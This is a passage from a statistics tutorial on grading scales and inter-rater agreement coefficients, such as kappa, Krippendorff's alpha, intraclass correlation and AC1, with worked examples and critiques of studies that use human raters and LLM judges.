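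The table gives the intraclass correlation, a reliability coefficient suited to numerical scores, when workers rated each quality in a separate task.

| Quality rated | Six grades | Magnitude estimation | RankME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naturalness | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.42 |
| Overall quality | 0.41 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| Informativeness | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.82 |

For overall quality, only RankME separated all three systems, while the other two methods left the top two tied. But besides offering more scores, magnitude estimation gives every worker the same sentence for comparison, and RankME also has workers compare the outputs directly. Either of these features could improve agreement on its own. When workers rated all three qualities in one task, six grades did best for informativeness, at 0.93 against 0.59 and 0.72 for the other two methods. The study is therefore good evidence that task design matters,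 but it provides only weak evidence against using six grades.

*Baby Bear* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2024) is a later comparison that kept more of the task the same. It collected ten ratings of the sentiment of each of 100 product reviews on a seven-grade scale, a slider and a blank line that raters clicked. The intraclass correlation for a single rater was 0.74 with both the seven-grade scale and the slider, and 0.64 with the blank line. The slider and the line offer the same range of answers, so the interface seems to have affected reliability more than the choice between seven grades and a continuous scale.

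The number of grades also affects LLM judges, though not always in the same direction. In *Change the Number, Change the Answer*, Jo, Kim and Hee (2026) had five LLMs score 11,700 texts for political leaning, sentiment or toxicity on scales with 3, 5, 11 and 21 points, in whole numbers or with decimals. Changing only the number of points moved an average of 18.2% of texts into a different third of the scale. Some movement is unavoidable with whole numbers, because on a three-point scale a text slightly below the middle has to be scored at either the middle or the bottom.

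For sentiment, the three-point scale in whole numbers agreed least with the human scores, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.90, while other scales reached as high as 0.95. It did best for political leaning, where the average score for matching the human labels of left, centre and right fell from 0.58 with three points to 0.48 with 21. The scoring rule probably explains part of that fall, because Jo and colleagues counted a text as left-leaning only if its score was in the lowest third of the scale. A mildly left-leaning sentence might be rated "left" on the three-point scale but get 8 out of 20 on the 21-point scale, which counts as centre. The human labels also described the outlet that published the sentence, not the sentence itself.

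### Li and colleagues on 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* that people and LLM judges agree best on a scale from 0 to 5. Twelve graduate students and six LLM judges scored the same 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. The items came in equal numbers from six benchmarks, covering sentence similarity, toxicity, moral choices, truthfulness, summaries and general instructions. The students used the scales in random order, in sessions at least about a week apart.

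Li and colleagues averaged the students' and judges' scores separately for each item, then calculated the intraclass correlation between the two averages. They also calculated it within each group.

| Measure | 0–5 | 0–10 | 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between people and judges | 0.853 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
| Correlation among people | 0.957 | 0.941 | 0.953 |
| Correlation among LLM judges | 0.944 | 0.950 | 0.947 |
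| Average gap between people and judges, as a share of the scale | 0.111 | 0.122 | 0.115 |

Raters could use fractions on every scale, so the study tested the effect of the numerical range, not the number of grades. A rater who used one decimal place on the 0–5 scale had 51 possible scores, while one who kept to whole numbers on the 0–10 scale had 11. The 0–5 scale could therefore have been the finer one in practice, so the result isn't evidence for six grades over eleven or 101.

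The differences are also small for a sample of 150 items. Li and colleagues give no confidence intervals, but Fisher's transformation, ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)), gives rough ones. With two sets of scores, the transformed value has a standard error of about 0.082. The 95% intervals are 0.80 to 0.89 for the 0–5 scale, 0.74 to 0.85 for 0–10 and 0.79 to 0.88 for 0–100. If the three results came from separate samples, the gap between 0–5 and 0–10 would be 1.3 standard errors and the gap between 0–5 and 0–100 would be 0.4, both well below the usual significance threshold of about 2.

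The same people scored the same items on every scale, which makes the comparison more sensitive than one between separate samples. An item that happened to lower agreement on one scale probably lowered it on the others. The gap between 0–5 and 0–10 would pass the threshold if the sampling errors of the two coefficients correlated at more than about 0.54, which is quite plausible. For 0–5 and 0–100, the errors would have to correlate at more than 0.96. So 0–10 may really have done worse than 0–5 with these raters, but there is no good evidence that 0–5 is better than 0–100.

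The results by benchmark and by judge fit that reading, with agreement lowest on the 0–10 scale for five of the six benchmarks and five of the six judges. The scale with the highest agreement varied more, and was 0–5 for four benchmarks, 0–100 for sentence similarity and 0–10 for MT-Bench, the general-instruction benchmark. These rankings mean little, though, because each benchmark has only 25 items. MT-Bench's highest agreement, 0.570, has an interval of roughly 0.24 to 0.78.

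These intervals account only for the choice of items, and a different dozen raters might also have changed the result. On the 0–10 scale, reliability among the six men fell to 0.836, from 0.904 on 0–5, while among the six women it hardly changed (0.932 and 0.933). One or two people who used the 0–10 scale oddly could have caused much of the dip.

The judges also added randomness. Li and colleagues reran two of them at four settings of temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. Gemini's agreement with people on the 0–100 scale was 0.704 at one setting and 0.784 at the next, a larger difference than between any two scales in the pooled results. Agreement was still lower on the 0–10 scale than on the 0–5 scale in all eight comparisons, though they all used the same human scores.

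The same problem affects the study's finding that a judge's scores change with the scale. On MT-Bench, the judges' scores on the three scales had an average intraclass correlation of only 0.74. But the judges ran at a temperature of 1, and nobody had them score the items twice on the same scale, so some of that inconsistency would probably have appeared without any change of scale.

### Averaging ordinal grades

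Averaging treats the steps between grades as equal, which an ordinal scale doesn't guarantee. Strictly, an ordinal scale supports only statistics that depend on order, such as the median.

The choice can reverse a comparison. Suppose two systems each answer 100 questions.

| System | Wrong (0) | Partly right (1) | Right (2) | Mean | Right | At least partly right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 40 | 0 | 60 | 1.2 | 60% | 60% |
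| Q | 10 | 70 | 20 | 1.1 | 20% | 90% |

System P has the higher mean. But if a partly right answer is nearly as useful as a right one and deserves 1.5 points, Q's mean rises to 1.45 while P's stays at 1.2. P has the higher median, 2 against Q's 1, and would have it however useful partly right answers were, because the median does not depend on the size of the steps between grades.

Roitero and colleagues accept that the mean is formally wrong for such grades but use it anyway. In their example, one statement gets four judgements of "pants on fire" (the lowest level of truthfulness) and six of "false", while another gets six of "false" and four of "true". The median is "false" for both, though the second statement's grades are clearly higher. When they aggregated their workers' judgements, the means agreed with the experts' verdicts better than the medians did. This is a good practical argument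 for the mean, at least when the labels are roughly evenly spaced.

Belz and Kow also object to using common significance tests on grades from a short list. These tests assume numerical, normally distributed data, so using them on such grades can make differences look more significant than they are. This matters most in small studies, because with hundreds of outputs the average grade is close to normally distributed even when the individual grades are not. However, a large sample does not make the steps between grades equal.

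A simple check shows when the size of the steps matters. If the step from wrong to partly right is worth a, and the step from partly right to right is worth b, a system's average is:

average = a × (share at least partly right) + b × (share right)

Suppose answers are graded wrong, partly right or right, where a is the value of the step from wrong to partly right and b is the value of the step from partly right to right. If 60% of system P's answers are right and the rest are wrong, P averages 0.6a + 0.6b. If 20% of system Q's answers are right and another 70% are partly right, Q averages 0.9a + 0.2b, so Q is ahead whenever a is more than a third larger than b. If one system had both the higher share of right answers and the higher share of answers that were at least partly right, it would have the higher average whatever the steps were worth. A researcher who compares P and Q by averaging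 grades of 0, 1 and 2 assumes that a partly right answer is worth exactly half a right one.

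## How agreement on ordered grades is calculated

Suppose Ruth and Omar each grade the same 100 outputs as 0, 1 or 2. The table shows how many outputs got each pair of grades.

| | Omar: 2 | Omar: 1 | Omar: 0 | Ruth's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth: 2 | 31 | 4 | 0 | 35 |
| Ruth: 1 | 4 | 30 | 0 | 34 |
| Ruth: 0 | 0 | 0 | 31 | 31 |
| Omar's total | 35 | 34 | 31 | 100 |

The two graders disagree on eight outputs, always by one grade, and neither is harsher overall. Their agreement ranges from 0.88 to 0.97, depending on the formula.

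### Cohen's kappa

Observed agreement is (31 + 30 + 31) / 100 = 0.92.

Cohen's kappa compares this with how often Ruth and Omar would match if each kept their own mix of grades but handed them out without reading. Both give a 2 to 35% of outputs, so by chance they would both give a 2 to 0.35 × 0.35, or about 12%, of them. Adding the other two grades gives:

expected agreement = 0.35² + 0.34² + 0.31² = 0.1225 + 0.1156 + 0.0961 = 0.3342

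Kappa is the share of the possible agreement above chance that the raters achieved:

kappa = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected) = (0.92 − 0.3342) / (1 − 0.3342) = 0.88

A rough standard error for kappa is √(observed × (1 − observed) / number of outputs) / (1 − expected). Here it is 0.041, so the 95% interval is about 0.80 to 0.96, which is wide for two raters who disagreed only eight times.

Other coefficients use the same formula but define chance agreement differently. Artstein and Poesio compare kappa with two of them. The coefficient S assumes that all grades are equally likely, so expected agreement on a three-grade scale is always a third. Scott's pi pools the two raters' grades and assumes that both raters give each grade at its pooled rate. For Ruth and Omar, all three coefficients are 0.88, because the two raters have the same total for each grade and those totals are nearly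 even. If the scale had two more grades that nobody used, S would rise to 0.90, but kappa and pi would not change.

Fleiss's kappa extends the calculation to three or more raters by counting the pairs of raters who gave each output the same grade. Despite its name, it generalises Scott's pi, not Cohen's kappa.

If both raters give every output the same single grade, expected agreement is 1 and kappa is undefined (0/0). *A Judge Should Know What Changed* records such cases as 0. The grades may well be correct, but they are no evidence that the raters can tell good outputs from bad ones.

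Matches by chance are more common when there are fewer grades. *CheckerBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents can write programs that find bugs in code, compared an LLM judge's yes/no labels with the majority label of three people. The judge matched the majority on 556 of 600 labels, or 92.7%, slightly more often than Ruth and Omar matched each other. But the agreement expected by chance was 0.506, so kappa was lower than theirs, at 0.85.

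Pooling the 600 labels from six sets of 100 also affected that figure. The separate kappas for the sets range from 0.76 to 0.86 and average 0.82. The judge's share of yes labels ranged from 24% to 79% across sets. Combining the sets made the overall split between yes and no more even, which reduced expected agreement from an average of 0.60 to 0.51 and so raised kappa. Part of the pooled figure therefore reflects differences between the sets, not the judge's ability to tell outputs apart within a set.

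### Weighted kappa

Cohen's kappa counts a disagreement between grades of 2 and 1 the same as one between 2 and 0. Weighted kappa gives each disagreement a weight, then compares the average weight with the average expected by chance. Quadratic weights are the squared differences between the grades, so a one-grade disagreement has a weight of 1 and a two-grade disagreement has a weight of 4.

Ruth and Omar have eight one-grade disagreements in 100 outputs:

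observed cost = 8 × 1 / 100 = 0.08

The idea of chance is the same as for Cohen's kappa, with each rater keeping their own mix of grades. For each pair of different grades, the calculation multiplies the two shares by the cost, then doubles the result because either rater could give the higher grade:

expected cost = 2 × (0.35 × 0.34 × 1 + 0.34 × 0.31 × 1 + 0.35 × 0.31 × 4) = 1.3168

weighted kappa = 1 − observed cost / expected cost = 1 − 0.08 / 1.3168 = 0.94

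Weighted kappa is higher than Cohen's kappa here only because the raters' disagreements are small. If all eight disagreements had been between a 2 and a 0, observed agreement would still be 0.92 and Cohen's kappa 0.88, but weighted kappa would fall to 0.77.

Weighted kappa also depends on the choice of weights. Linear weights, which *A Judge Should Know What Changed* used for its ordered verdicts, make the penalty for a disagreement equal to the difference between the two grades. They reduce Ruth and Omar's figure from 0.94 to 0.91. Readers can't properly interpret a weighted kappa unless the paper names the weights.

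An advantage of quadratic weights is that quadratic-weighted kappa equals the correlation between two raters' grades when the raters have the same total for each grade. Under the assumptions of the true-score model, that correlation is their reliability, so real differences between outputs explain about 94% of the variation in Ruth's and Omar's grades. Cohen's kappa can't be interpreted this way. The drawback is that quadratic weights treat the steps between grades as equal.

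### Krippendorff's alpha

Krippendorff's alpha also compares observed disagreement with expected disagreement, but it pools everyone's grades and defines chance as drawing pairs from the pool, regardless of who gave them. In *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, Krippendorff (2011) gives versions for different kinds of scale. The ordinal version measures the distance between two grades by how often raters used them and the grades in between:

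d(c, k) = (n_c + … + n_k) − (n_c + n_k) / 2

Here n_c is the number of times grade c appears in the pool, and the first bracket adds up the counts for every grade from c to k. Ruth and Omar's pool contains 62 0s, 68 1s and 70 2s. The distance from 0 to 1 is 65, from 1 to 2 is 69, and from 0 to 2 is 134. Alpha is then:

alpha = 1 − (n − 1) × Σ o_ck d(c, k)² / Σ n_c n_k d(c, k)²

The sums cover each pair of different grades once, n is the size of the pool, and o_ck, with two raters, is the number of outputs that got grades c and k. The only disagreements are the eight between 1 and 2, so:

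alpha = 1 − (199 × 8 × 69²) / (62 × 68 × 65² + 68 × 70 × 69² + 62 × 70 × 134²) = 0.94

This method avoids assuming equal steps between grades, but it makes the size of each step depend on how often raters used each grade. The gap between "partly right" and "right" can therefore change when a researcher adds more outputs, even if the meaning of the grades stays the same.

Alpha works with any number of raters and with missing grades. If an output has m grades, the calculation compares every pair of them and gives each ordered pair a weight of 1/(m − 1), so each grade has the same influence. An output with only one grade is excluded. In Krippendorff's example, four people judge 12 items and 7 of the 48 judgements are missing. Alpha is 0.743 if the categories are treated as unordered, 0.815 if they are treated as ordered and 0.849 if they are treated as equally spaced.

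### Intraclass correlation and the number of raters

The intraclass correlation separates the variation in scores into differences between outputs, differences between raters, and everything else. Li and colleagues give two formulas, for n outputs and k raters:

single-rater correlation = (MS_I − MS_E) / (MS_I + (k − 1)MS_E + (k/n)(MS_R − MS_E))

average-of-raters correlation = (MS_I − MS_E) / (MS_I + (1/n)(MS_R − MS_E))

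MS_I is k times the variance of the outputs' average scores, and MS_R is n times the variance of the raters' averages. MS_E is the sum of squared deviations left after removing the differences between outputs and between raters, divided by (n − 1)(k − 1). Ruth and Omar have the same average, so MS_R is 0. MS_I is 1.290 and MS_E is 0.040. These values give 0.94 for a single rater and 0.97 for the average of the two.

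The higher figure doesn't mean that they agree better. It describes the reliability of a different measurement, their average grade, in which some of their individual errors cancel out. If the errors are unrelated, averaging k raters divides the error variance by k. With true variance T and error variance E, reliability therefore rises from T / (T + E) to T / (T + E/k). Writing the second expression in terms of the first gives the Spearman-Brown formula:

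r_k = k × r₁ / (1 + (k − 1) × r₁)

For Ruth and Omar, that is 2 × 0.94 / 1.94 = 0.97. Substituting the single-rater correlation for r₁ and cancelling terms gives exactly the average-of-raters correlation. If one rater has a reliability of 0.50, the average of two raters has 0.67, the average of three has 0.75 and the average of five has 0.83.

Rearranging the formula makes it possible to compare panels of different sizes:

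r₁ = r_k / (k − (k − 1) × r_k)

In the study by Li and colleagues, the twelve students as a group had slightly higher consistency on the 0–5 scale than the six LLM judges (0.957 against 0.944) because there were twice as many of them. The formula gives 0.65 for a single student and 0.74 for a single LLM judge.

Adding raters does not remove errors they share. With enough raters, the reliability of their average approaches 1. But in the earlier example, where the correct grades have a variance of 0.6 and the shared error has a variance of 0.1, the correct grades account for at most 0.6 / 0.7, or 86%, of the variance in that average. The formula also does not apply to majority votes, which many studies use instead of averages.

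### When one rater is always harsher

Suppose a third rater, Ines, grades each of the 69 outputs that Ruth gave a 1 or a 2 one point lower than Ruth did.

| Figure | Ruth and Ines |
|---|---|
| Correlation | 1.00 |
| Observed agreement | 0 |
| Cohen's kappa | −0.33 |
| Quadratic-weighted kappa | 0.33 |
| Single-rater intraclass correlation | 0.34 |
| Krippendorff's ordinal alpha | 0.01 |

Correlation ignores a constant difference between two graders, so it is perfect even when one always grades exactly one point higher than the other. Cronbach's alpha, which is easily confused with Krippendorff's alpha, also ignores a constant difference because it measures consistency, not agreement.

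Weighted kappa and Krippendorff's alpha give different results here because they define chance differently. The average squared difference between Ruth's and Ines's grades is 1. Weighted kappa calculates chance from each rater's own distribution of grades, lenient for Ruth and harsh for Ines. This gives an expected squared difference of 1.5, so the raters agree more than they would by chance. Krippendorff's alpha combines their grades into one pool, which lowers the expected squared difference to about 1, so by this measure they agree no more than chance.

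Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, consider it a serious fault that kappa can be higher when raters have different habits. Artstein and Poesio see some merit in this, because when an optimistic stock analyst and a pessimistic one recommend the same share, their agreement is more convincing than agreement between two optimists. But they still recommend pi or alpha for measuring reliability. That seems right for grading, because a researcher who replaces Ruth with Ines will get different grades.

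The choice between kappa and alpha usually matters less than it does for Ruth and Ines. Artstein and Poesio had to experiment a lot to construct an example in which kappa and pi fell on opposite sides of 0.80, and even then the values were 0.8013 and 0.7995. The difference between kappa and pi also shrinks as the number of raters grows.

The effect of a harsh grader on a comparison depends on which systems she grades. If Ines grades every system, she lowers all their averages by about the same amount, so the comparison is still valid. If Ruth grades system A and Ines grades system B, system B will look worse than it is because Ines is harsh.

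In *IHBench* (2026), a test of how voice agents recover from interruptions, one of the two LLM judges was more lenient. Its pass rate for each model was roughly 0.06 plus 1.04 times the stricter judge's, so a model that passed 50% of the time with the strict judge would pass about 58% of the time with the lenient one. Yet the two judges ranked the models almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.95. *IHBench* argues that the leniency affects none of its conclusions because each comparison uses a single judge. That is true for rankings, but any claim about how often a model recovers still depends on the judge.

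### One comparison, several impressions

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, asked models to work out a hidden formula from simulated experiments. An LLM judge then compared each proposed formula with the hidden one and graded it on five levels:

- 0 for an invalid or unrelated formula
- 0.25 for the relevant variables or trend
- 0.5 for the published formula on which the hidden one was based
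- 0.75 for the published formula plus most of the added terms
- 1 for the complete structure

Five experts graded 135 of the proposed formulas without seeing the judge's grades. The judge matched the experts' majority grade on 66.7% of them and was within one level of it on 98.5%. Quadratic-weighted kappa was 0.84. The judge appears to be wrong a third of the time if only exact matches count as agreement, but hardly ever if grades one level apart also count.

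Cohen's kappa would give a different figure again, because it corrects for the agreement expected by chance. Huang and colleagues chose the sample so that the judge's grades were spread roughly evenly over four groups, with the rare 0s included among the 0.25s. If one rater uses four grades equally often, expected agreement is 0.25 however the other rater grades, so kappa would be about (0.667 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.56.

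The 98.5% is less impressive than it looks, because a judge that chose among four levels uniformly at random would be within one level of the experts between 50% and 75% of the time. Weighted kappa can also overstate agreement. Suppose the judge and the experts used each of four levels equally often, but the judge always swapped the lowest two levels with each other and the highest two with each other. Its quadratic-weighted kappa would be 0.60 even though it never gave the right grade.

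Huang and colleagues consider weighted kappa the right summary because exact agreement treats a near miss like a large error. They mainly use the grades to compare models' average scores, and weighted kappa is reasonable for that as long as the near misses don't mostly go in one direction. But the difference between 0.75 and 1 is crucial for a claim about how often a model recovers the complete law, and weighted kappa can hide mistakes between those two grades.

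They also compared the judge with the experts' agreement among themselves. The average weighted kappa between pairs of experts was also 0.84, with a range of 0.74 to 0.90. But each expert was compared with another individual, while the judge was compared with the majority of five experts, which should contain less error. A sixth expert as reliable as the other five would probably have had a kappa above 0.84 with that majority.

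### Where the thresholds come from

Researchers often describe a kappa as "substantial" or "almost perfect", labels that come from *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data* (Landis and Koch, 1977).

| Kappa | Label |
|---|---|
| Below 0 | Poor |
| 0 to 0.20 | Slight |
| 0.21 to 0.40 | Fair |
| 0.41 to 0.60 | Moderate |
| 0.61 to 0.80 | Substantial |
| 0.81 to 1 | Almost perfect |

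Landis and Koch called these divisions "clearly arbitrary" and offered them to help discuss one example, in which two neurologists sorted patients into four classes from certain to doubtful multiple sclerosis. The neurologists agreed on 64 of 149 patients from Winnipeg. Even in this example, the label depends on which coefficient is used. The published counts give a Cohen's kappa of 0.21, which is "fair", and a quadratic-weighted kappa of 0.52, which is "moderate".

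The other common convention treats 0.80 as good and 0.67 to 0.80 as enough for tentative conclusions. Artstein and Poesio trace it to a 1980 book by Krippendorff on content analysis, the systematic coding of texts. An influential 1996 paper by Jean Carletta brought it into computational linguistics, where it became a target for researchers to meet. Krippendorff's original passage about 0.67 was very cautious, and he later called even 0.80 a low standard. A 2002 textbook that reviewed several proposals concluded that everyone would accept 0.90 and most would accept 0.80 in most situations, but that there was great disagreement about anything lower.

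These thresholds do not transfer between scales. In Krippendorff's example of four people and 12 items, the same judgements give an alpha below 0.80 if the categories are treated as unordered and above 0.80 if they are treated as ordinal. Hayes and Krippendorff report a larger difference for five people who rated the tone of 40 newspaper articles on a four-point scale. Alpha was 0.76 with the ordinal formula and 0.48 with the unordered one.

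The number of grades affects how often raters must agree to reach a given threshold. *Reading Between The Lines* (2026), a study of simulated legal conversations, set its own cut-offs for prevalence-adjusted kappa, which, like S, assumes that all grades are equally likely. It counted 0.70 or more as strong agreement and did not use measures below 0.60 as evidence for its main claims. Stating the cut-offs is good practice, but to reach 0.70, raters must give the same grade to 85% of items on a two-grade scale, 80% on a three-grade scale and 76% on a five-grade scale.

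Fixed thresholds also don't account for sampling error. According to the textbook chapter *Benchmarking Inter-Rater Reliability Coefficients*, a coefficient of 0.50, which the usual scales call "moderate", is not significantly different from zero when two raters put ten items into two categories. In the chapter's simulations, random ratings sometimes received the label "excellent". The chapter proposes giving a study the highest label that its true coefficient has at least a 95% chance of reaching.

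In the newspaper example, Hayes and Krippendorff drew repeated samples from the ratings and found a 95% interval of 0.71 to 0.81 for alpha. There was about a 1% chance that the true alpha was below 0.70 and about a 95% chance that it was below 0.80. The ratings are therefore good enough for a study that needs an alpha of 0.70, but almost certainly not for one that needs 0.80.

### Choosing a coefficient

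Cohen's kappa and weighted kappa, as defined above, require two raters who both grade every output. Fleiss's kappa allows more raters, but it requires the same number of grades for each output and treats the grades as unordered categories. The intraclass formulas require every rater to grade every output. Only Krippendorff's alpha can be calculated directly when some grades are missing.

| Rating design | Coefficient | Effect of a consistently harsh rater |
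|---|---|---|
| Two raters, yes/no or unordered grades | Cohen's kappa | Lowers it, but chance absorbs part of the difference |
| Two raters, ordered grades | Weighted kappa, with the weights named | Lowers it, but chance absorbs part of the difference |
| Three or more raters, unordered grades | Fleiss's kappa | Lowers it |
| Any number of raters, ordered grades, gaps allowed | Krippendorff's ordinal alpha | Lowers it |
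| Numerical scores, one rater per output in the main study | Single-rater intraclass correlation | Lowers it |
| Numerical scores, the average of k raters in the main study | Average-of-raters intraclass correlation | Lowers it, but less than for a single rater |
| Only the order of the outputs matters | Rank correlation, alongside an agreement coefficient | None |

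## What happens to agreement figures when one grade dominates

The 100 outputs Ruth and Omar graded were spread evenly over the three grades. Suppose they now grade 100 outputs from a better system, most of which deserve a 2. They again agree on 92, and all eight disagreements are again between a 2 and a 1.

| | Omar: 2 | Omar: 1 | Omar: 0 | Ruth's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth: 2 | 90 | 4 | 0 | 94 |
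| Ruth: 1 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Ruth: 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Omar's total | 94 | 5 | 1 | 100 |

Cohen's kappa was 0.88 for the first batch and is 0.30 for this one. Two other coefficients, PABAK and AC1, are 0.88 and 0.92 for this batch. Statisticians have argued about this gap since at least 1990, and both positions now appear in papers on AI evaluation.

### Five coefficients for one table

Kappa falls because two people who each give a 2 to 94% of outputs would match on most of them without reading:

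expected agreement = 0.94² + 0.05² + 0.01² = 0.8862

kappa = (0.92 − 0.8862) / (1 − 0.8862) = 0.30

Luck alone would produce about 89 matches. That leaves 11 for the raters to earn by reading, and Ruth and Omar earned about three.

Quadratic-weighted kappa falls from 0.94 to 0.53:

expected cost = 2 × (0.94 × 0.05 × 1 + 0.05 × 0.01 × 1 + 0.94 × 0.01 × 4) = 0.1702

weighted kappa = 1 − 0.08 / 0.1702 = 0.53

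In the true-score model, the average squared difference between two raters' grades is twice their error variance, so the error variance is 0.04 in both batches. But the total variance of the grades drops from 0.66 in the first batch to 0.09 in the second, so the share due to error rises from 6% to 47%.

The weighted kappa of 0.53 also depends heavily on the one output that both raters gave a 0. If they had both given it a 2, kappa would be 0.16.

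Byrt, Bishop and Carlin proposed PABAK, short for prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa, in 1993. *RupeeBias* (2026), an audit of the economic guidance that language models give to Indian users, states the formula for k grades:

PABAK = (k × observed agreement − 1) / (k − 1) = (3 × 0.92 − 1) / 2 = 0.88

This is the coefficient S under another name. It depends only on observed agreement and the number of grades, so it is the same for both batches.

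The statistician Kilem Gwet proposed AC1 in 2008. Gwet assumes that raters guess only on outputs they find hard, and that only guesses can match by luck. AC1 estimates the share of guesses from the spread of the grades. With q grades, and with p as the average share of outputs that the two raters give a particular grade:

share of guesses = Σ p(1 − p) / (1 − 1/q) = 0.1138 / 0.6667 = 0.171

chance agreement = share of guesses / q = 0.171 / 3 = 0.057

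AC1 = (0.92 − 0.057) / (1 − 0.057) = 0.92

As the grades bunch together, the chance agreement in kappa rises towards 1, while the chance agreement in AC1 falls towards 0.

AC2 is the version of AC1 for ordered grades and gives partial credit for near misses. With quadratic weights on a three-grade scale, a match earns 1, a one-grade disagreement earns 0.75 and a two-grade disagreement earns 0. Ruth and Omar's weighted agreement is 0.92 + 0.08 × 0.75 = 0.98. Chance agreement is Σ p(1 − p) times the sum of the weights over all nine cells of the table, divided by q(q − 1). That is 0.1138 × 6 / 6 = 0.1138, so AC2 is (0.98 − 0.1138) / (1 − 0.1138) = 0.98.

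### Agreement on each grade

None of these coefficients shows where the raters disagree. A simpler calculation does:

agreement on a grade = 2 × outputs that both raters gave the grade / (Ruth's total + Omar's total for the grade)

In the second batch, agreement was 180 / 188 = 0.96 on grade 2, 2 / 10 = 0.20 on grade 1, and 1.00 on grade 0, which only one output received. In the first batch, the figures for grades 2, 1 and 0 were 0.89, 0.88 and 1.00. A batch's observed agreement is the average of its three figures, weighted by how often the raters used each grade, so it mostly reflects agreement on the most common grade.

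When a scale has only two grades and one is rare, kappa is close to the agreement on the rare grade. Suppose both raters give the common grade to a outputs and the rare grade to d outputs, and they disagree on b outputs in one direction and c in the other. Then:

kappa = 2(ad − bc) / ((a + b)(b + d) + (a + c)(c + d))

If a is much larger than the other counts, kappa depends almost entirely on the terms that contain a, and it is approximately 2d / (2d + b + c), which is the agreement on the rare grade. A kappa of 0.30 beside 95% agreement therefore usually means that the raters agree on the common grade and mostly disagree about which outputs deserve the rare one.

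### Whether the low kappa is an artefact

Feinstein and Cicchetti described the problem in 1990 as a paradox, because two raters can agree on nearly everything and still have a low kappa. They attributed the low kappa to the lopsided totals rather than to the raters. Byrt, Bishop and Carlin thought kappa alone was misleading for comparing studies, and recommended reporting measures of bias and prevalence with it. Gwet replaced kappa's method of estimating chance agreement with a different one.

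Defenders of kappa and of Krippendorff's alpha reply that the low figure is correct. Krippendorff argues that grades with almost no variation provide almost no evidence that raters can tell one grade from another. Artstein and Poesio agree. They accept that raters of very skewed data can be right about nearly every item and still get a low coefficient, but point out that indiscriminate grading would also be right about nearly every item. They judge reliability in such data by whether raters agree on the rare categories.

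Suppose first that Ruth gets bored and gives every output in the second batch a 2, while Omar's grades stay the same.

| Figure | First batch | Second batch | Second batch, Ruth always gives a 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed agreement | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.88 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Quadratic-weighted kappa | 0.94 | 0.53 | 0 |
| Krippendorff's ordinal alpha | 0.94 | 0.31 | −0.03 |
| PABAK | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
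| AC1 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Agreement on grade 1 | 0.88 | 0.20 | 0 |

PABAK and AC1 both rise when Ruth stops reading and gives every answer the same grade. AC1's estimate of the share of guesses falls from 17% to 9% because her grades are more uniform. The kappas fall to 0 because observed and expected agreement are equal whenever one rater gives only one grade.

When one grade dominates, kappa can fall even if the raters are just as careful. Suppose two raters grade outputs as right or wrong, and each independently misgrades 5% of them at random. They agree on 90.5% of outputs, whatever proportion is right. But kappa is 0.81 if half the outputs are right and 0.45 if 95% are right.

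But the lower figure does reflect a real problem. When 95% of outputs are right, half of the outputs each rater marks as wrong are actually right, so the same error rate makes the grades much less useful for finding bad outputs. AC1 also changes between the two mixes, rising from 0.81 to 0.89, even though the raters' ability is the same.

So kappa is a poor measure of how careful raters are. Kappa or alpha is still more relevant than AC1 for comparing systems and validating metrics, because both uses depend on telling outputs apart, and AC1 is a poor measure of whether grades do that. AC1 also adds little to observed agreement when grades are very skewed. In the second batch, AC1 is 0.915 and observed agreement is 0.92.

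### Raters who never use the rare grade

A case similar to the bored Ruth appears in real data. In *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs*, Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2025) had three language models judge answers from medical chatbots. One question was whether an answer suggested lab tests or a specialist, and the judges nearly always said no.

| Pair of judges | Observed agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
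|---|---|---|---|
| Llama and OLMo | 97.58% | 0.000 | 0.98 |
| Llama and Qwen | 96.22% | 0.000 | 0.96 |
| OLMo and Qwen | 96.24% | 0.375 | 0.96 |

The figures are consistent with Llama never grading an answer yes. In that case, OLMo graded 2.4% of the answers yes and Qwen 3.8%, and those rates reproduce the kappa of 0.375 between them. The AC1 values follow from the same assumption. About 1.2% of the answers got a yes from both OLMo and Qwen, so their yes grades were partly consistent. Llama and Qwen had no yes grades in common, yet their observed agreement and AC1 are practically the same as those for OLMo and Qwen.

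Liu and colleagues take the low kappas as a sign that the judges disagree about which answers deserve a yes. Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Move Fast and Mend Things*, interpret a similar pattern the opposite way. They used a language model to label and summarise Reddit posts about harm from AI, and two annotators checked its work. For three features of the posts, one annotator accepted every label. One of these features was the post author's objective, for which the other annotator rejected 3 of 12 labels. Kappa was 0 for all three, while AC1 ranged from 0.68 to 0.86.

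Rowe and colleagues describe the kappas as deflated and the reliability as consistently strong. But for those three features, there is no evidence that the two annotators could identify the same label as wrong. With only 8 to 14 labels in each sample, there is also little evidence that they could not.

The annotators also judged 100 summaries for factuality and completeness. The published percentages and coefficients are enough to reconstruct the counts.

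| | Factuality | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Both annotators accepted the summary | 90 | 92 |
| One accepted it and the other rejected it | 8 | 7 |
| Both rejected it | 2 | 1 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| AC1 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Agreement on rejections | 0.33 | 0.22 |

The factuality column is almost identical to Ruth and Omar's second batch. Despite the low kappa, the claim that 93% of summaries were factual is fairly safe. That figure was reached after the annotators settled their disagreements, but their separate figures were close to it, at 95% and 93%. The grades would be a much weaker standard for a metric that tried to predict which summaries were faulty, because the annotators agreed on just two faulty summaries before the discussion.

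### High agreement with no overlap

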